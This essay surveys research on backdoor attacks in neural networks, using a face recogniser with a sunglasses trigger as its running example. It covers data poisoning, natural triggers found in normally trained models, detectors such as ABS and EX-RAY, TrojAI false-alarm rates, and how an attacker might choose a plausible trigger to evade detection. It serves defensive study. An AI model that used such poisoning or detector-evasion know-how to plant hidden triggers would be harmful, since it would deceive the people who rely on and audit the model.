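Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, claim that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from the other features in a training set without making assumptions about the data or the attack. In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". The hat pictures used for training were correctly labelled and fairly realistic, so it isn't obvious what a detector should flag.

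Pasting a small tennis ball onto a picture can also make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball", even though no attacker has tampered with the model. The antler pattern that ABS found for the deer class is similar.

Many defences borrow from robust statistics and treat poisoned pictures as outliers. A statistician who knows that clean data should follow a bell curve can suspect points far from its centre. But there is no comparable description of what a collection of photographs should contain.

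Two collections could have identical pictures and labels even if an attacker added the hats in one and the cats' owners added them in the other. A detector given only the collection has to return the same result for both. Inspecting the trained model doesn't help either, because both collections would produce the same model, apart from random variation in training.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples, not a theorem. Their examples show that some backdoors look exactly like natural correlations, which is hard to dispute, but they don't show that all backdoors do. A defender who knows that forks aren't insects can be suspicious of a fork labelled "cicada". That knowledge is an assumption about the data, which Khaddaj and colleagues say a defender needs.

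### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues adopt is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define strength by how much one more example helps. For a feature φ, let *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*) be the model's average margin on pictures with that feature after training on *k* others like them. The margin is the score for the picture's label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength is

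$$s_\varphi(k)=g_\varphi(k+1)-g_\varphi(k)$$

and the assumption is that the trigger has a greater strength than any other feature that appears in the same number of pictures.

To find the strongest feature, the researchers train 100,000 small models, each on a random part of the training set, usually half. They estimate how much each picture affects a model's answers on the others, then search for groups of pictures that strongly reinforce one another. They delete the pictures that appear most often in these groups, usually 10% of the training set, and retrain.

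They tested this on eight CIFAR-10 backdoors triggered by small pixel patterns. Attack success rates had ranged from 16% to 99%, and all fell below 4%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed at first in one experiment, where the researchers poisoned 5% of the pictures. When they trained on half of the data, that half contained so many poisoned pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem. The researchers could diagnose it because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a defender wouldn't know this.

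An object trigger with a modest success rate may not fit the assumption. Suppose 850 pictures of forks labelled "cicada" raise the average margin for that label on fork pictures from −5 to −1. The model still usually gives another answer, and the average gain is 4/850, or about 0.005 per picture. If 850 correctly labelled pictures of a rare dog breed raise the average margin for the breed's label from −5 to 5, the gain is about 0.012 per picture. The method would then be more likely to delete the dog pictures than the fork pictures.

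A low success rate doesn't always defeat the method. The weakest of the eight backdoors worked only 16% of the time, yet the search ranked its poisoned pictures well above the clean ones, with an AUC of 0.934. However, for that attack the researchers took correctly labelled pictures of the target class and distorted them before adding the trigger. The trigger probably helped the model a lot on those pictures, even though it rarely overrode a clear picture of something else. When a picture containing a fork is relabelled, the fork has to override the rest of the picture even in training, so its strength should depend more closely on its success rate.

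Khaddaj and colleagues answer that if another feature is stronger than the backdoor, that feature would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the backdoor first. This makes sense for someone who wants to remove the most dangerous feature, but it doesn't tell the company whether anyone tampered with its recogniser. The company also couldn't use the method if it had only the finished model, because the method needs the training data.

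### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, measured how common natural triggers are. They collected 56 models that other people had trained normally: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse computer programs. For each type of planted trigger in earlier research, they searched for a natural equivalent. In images, they counted a trigger only if it was neither larger nor more noticeable than the planted version.

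Every model tested had at least one natural trigger, and there were 315 in total. One pattern covering 0.9% of the picture made a clean ImageNet model give the same wrong answer on 94% of 50,000 pictures. Across 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the best patch for each model worked 88% of the time on average.

Existing detectors found far fewer. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and the maskless optimiser described earlier found 65. These were all patches, while the new search also covered other kinds of trigger, which partly explains the gap.

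Some of the 315 are less surprising than others. One type replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class, so the model's answer can be expected to change. Slight warping of the image, by contrast, worked only 32% of the time on average in the CIFAR-10 models, so a warp that works almost every time would be better evidence of tampering than a patch that does.

Most of the image triggers in this study were patterns optimised for the model. They show that a successful reconstruction doesn't prove tampering, but they don't show how often ordinary sunglasses would make a clean recogniser identify everyone as the same person.

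### Two kinds of false alarm

A detector that finds a natural trigger may wrongly flag a clean model. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean model from the TrojAI competition with two classes of traffic sign, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS reconstructed a pattern resembling one of the symbols and flagged the model because the pattern changed its prediction from one class to the other. With settings loose enough to find large triggers, ABS flagged 218 of the 552 clean models in that round of the competition.

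According to the final report on the competition, 4–14% of the clean models in most rounds were misjudged by at least half of the teams. This rate is lower partly because it counts only shared mistakes and uses each team's best entry. The misjudged models had often undergone more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its input. The report doesn't establish that natural triggers caused the mistakes.

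Raj and colleagues reported a 50% false-alarm rate, which suggests that natural correlations may be an even bigger problem in a search through real objects.

In the other kind of false alarm, the defender correctly flags a backdoored model but names the wrong object, such as a hat for one of Wenger and colleagues' bandana backdoors. This is a success if the defender only has to detect the backdoor, but it may be scored as a failure if the defender also has to name the trigger.

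This mistake can also make a planted backdoor look innocent. If the company finds that many kinds of hat push the model's predictions towards the director's class, it might conclude that the model has learned to associate headgear with him. It should test other headwear before deciding, because the object with the strongest effect may be the attacker's trigger. But a clean model could also respond most strongly to one particular hat if the director often wears it.

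### Evidence from outside the model

If examining the model alone doesn't show whether a trigger was planted, the company can compare the model with a clean one trained on similar data. A natural trigger comes largely from the data, so it should often work on both models, while a planted one should work only on the suspect model. Tao and colleagues found some support for this when they constructed natural triggers using three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on five others with different designs. Most worked more than 70% of the time, although one type worked only about half the time on three of the models. Comparison with a clean model also helped TextCAVs identify all four secret triggers in the interpretability competition.

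But the company may not have a suitable clean model. If it trains its own on the supplier's photographs, any poisoned photographs will plant the same backdoor in it, and the link will look natural because both models have it. Some natural triggers also don't transfer well between models, so a link that appears only in the suspect model isn't proof of tampering.

With access to the training photographs, the company can check whether they account for the link. Photographs of various visitors in sunglasses, all labelled as the director, would be hard to explain as an innocent mistake. A link between sunglasses and the director would also be suspicious if none of his photographs showed sunglasses. That mismatch could expose the attack by Dao and colleagues, in which no poisoned photograph contains the trigger object. But it isn't conclusive either, because a clean model might react to sunglasses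 that look like the director's heavy eyebrows.

If the director does wear sunglasses in many of his photographs, the company can't tell from the pictures whether someone selected them for the sunglasses. Ordinary collections also contain many objects that appear together, which is how Wenger and colleagues found their jeans and chairs. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes checking every example in a large training set as practically impossible.

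A cheaper option is to ask how plausible the link is. A link between forks and cicadas has no obvious innocent explanation, while one between snow and huskies does. *EX-RAY* turns a similar judgement into a calculation:

1. Find the smallest set of inner activations that separates the original class from the target class. Swapping these activations between pictures of the two classes should also swap the model's answers.
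2. Find the set that separates pictures of the original class with the reconstructed trigger from the same pictures without it.
3. If the two sets overlap heavily, treat the trigger as natural, because it consists of features that already distinguish the classes.

Each set is a mask with values between 0 and 1. If *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the masks from the first two steps, the main test for a natural trigger is

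$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})\;>\;\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\;\sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the masks have sizes of 10 and 14 and their overlap is 9, the trigger counts as natural for any β below 0.9.

Liu and colleagues applied this test to the models that ABS had flagged in the second TrojAI round. It reduced the number of clean models flagged from 218 to 19, but also reduced the number of polygon-backdoored models detected from 254 to 198, out of 276. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 88%.

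An attacker can plant a link that looks plausible. If the director often wears sunglasses, *EX-RAY* could treat them as one of his distinguishing features and dismiss a real backdoor. A real attacker may also have reasons to choose a less conspicuous pairing of trigger and target than the random ones Casper and colleagues used, so plausibility may be less informative in practice than their experiments suggest.

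*Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that analyse program code, proposes judging how heavily the model relies on a feature instead of whether the feature is relevant. Sunglasses may be reasonable evidence that a photograph shows the director, but they shouldn't outweigh the person's face. The paper acknowledges that the boundary isn't always clear, because one feature can carry both useful information and bias from the training data.

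### Does the origin matter?

The company could also treat any strong, unwanted link as a fault, regardless of who created it. Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability as a weakness, planted or not, in a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs. A single kind of change must send most pictures from at least one class to a wrong answer, without changing how a person would classify them.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) also leaves out the origin in its formal definition of a patch trigger. It asks whether some patch τ exists that makes the model choose class *j* for every input in a specified set *A*:

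$$\exists\,\tau\;\;\forall x\in A:\quad \arg\max_{j'}N\big(x[I\mapsto\tau]\big)_{j'}=j$$

Here *N* is the model, and *x*[*I* ↦ τ] is the input with the pixels in region *I* replaced by the patch τ. The paper proves that for a common type of network, this problem is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. So there is probably no efficient method that always gives the right answer, even for a fixed patch in a known place.

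The company has a strong reason to ignore whether the trigger was planted, because an intruder in sunglasses gets through the door either way. It may also be able to repair the model without knowing who was responsible. Tao and colleagues retrained a clean CIFAR-10 model against the patches their search found, which reduced the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. But triggers made from half of another picture, the tested type most similar to a large object, still worked every time.

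Taken literally, this policy would also reject every model, since all 56 in the study had natural triggers. The company would need to decide how strong a link must be, and how easy to exploit, before rejecting a model. Ordinary sunglasses that work as a trigger on most people would be a more urgent problem than a pattern that someone must compute and print.

Liu and colleagues argue that a trigger's origin matters because developers shouldn't be blamed for similarities between classes that no training could avoid, and because users may be able to work around a natural trigger but shouldn't use a sabotaged model. Planted backdoors were also easier to remove in their experiments, whereas natural triggers may require better training data or reflect a real resemblance between two classes. The TrojAI final report prefers the term "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" because "trojan"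 implies intent to harm.

Who knows about the weakness may also depend on whether it was planted. An attacker who planted the link knows about it from the start and may have planted others, while anyone might find and exploit a natural weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only someone with a secret key can use. A sunglasses trigger is harder to keep secret, because a visitor wearing sunglasses could set off the backdoor by accident.

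A strong response to ordinary sunglasses is reason enough not to let the recogniser open doors by itself, whether the response was planted or learned by accident. But the company needs evidence of tampering to decide whether to trust the supplier's other models, such as mislabelled photographs or a response to sunglasses that clean models trained on similar data don't share.
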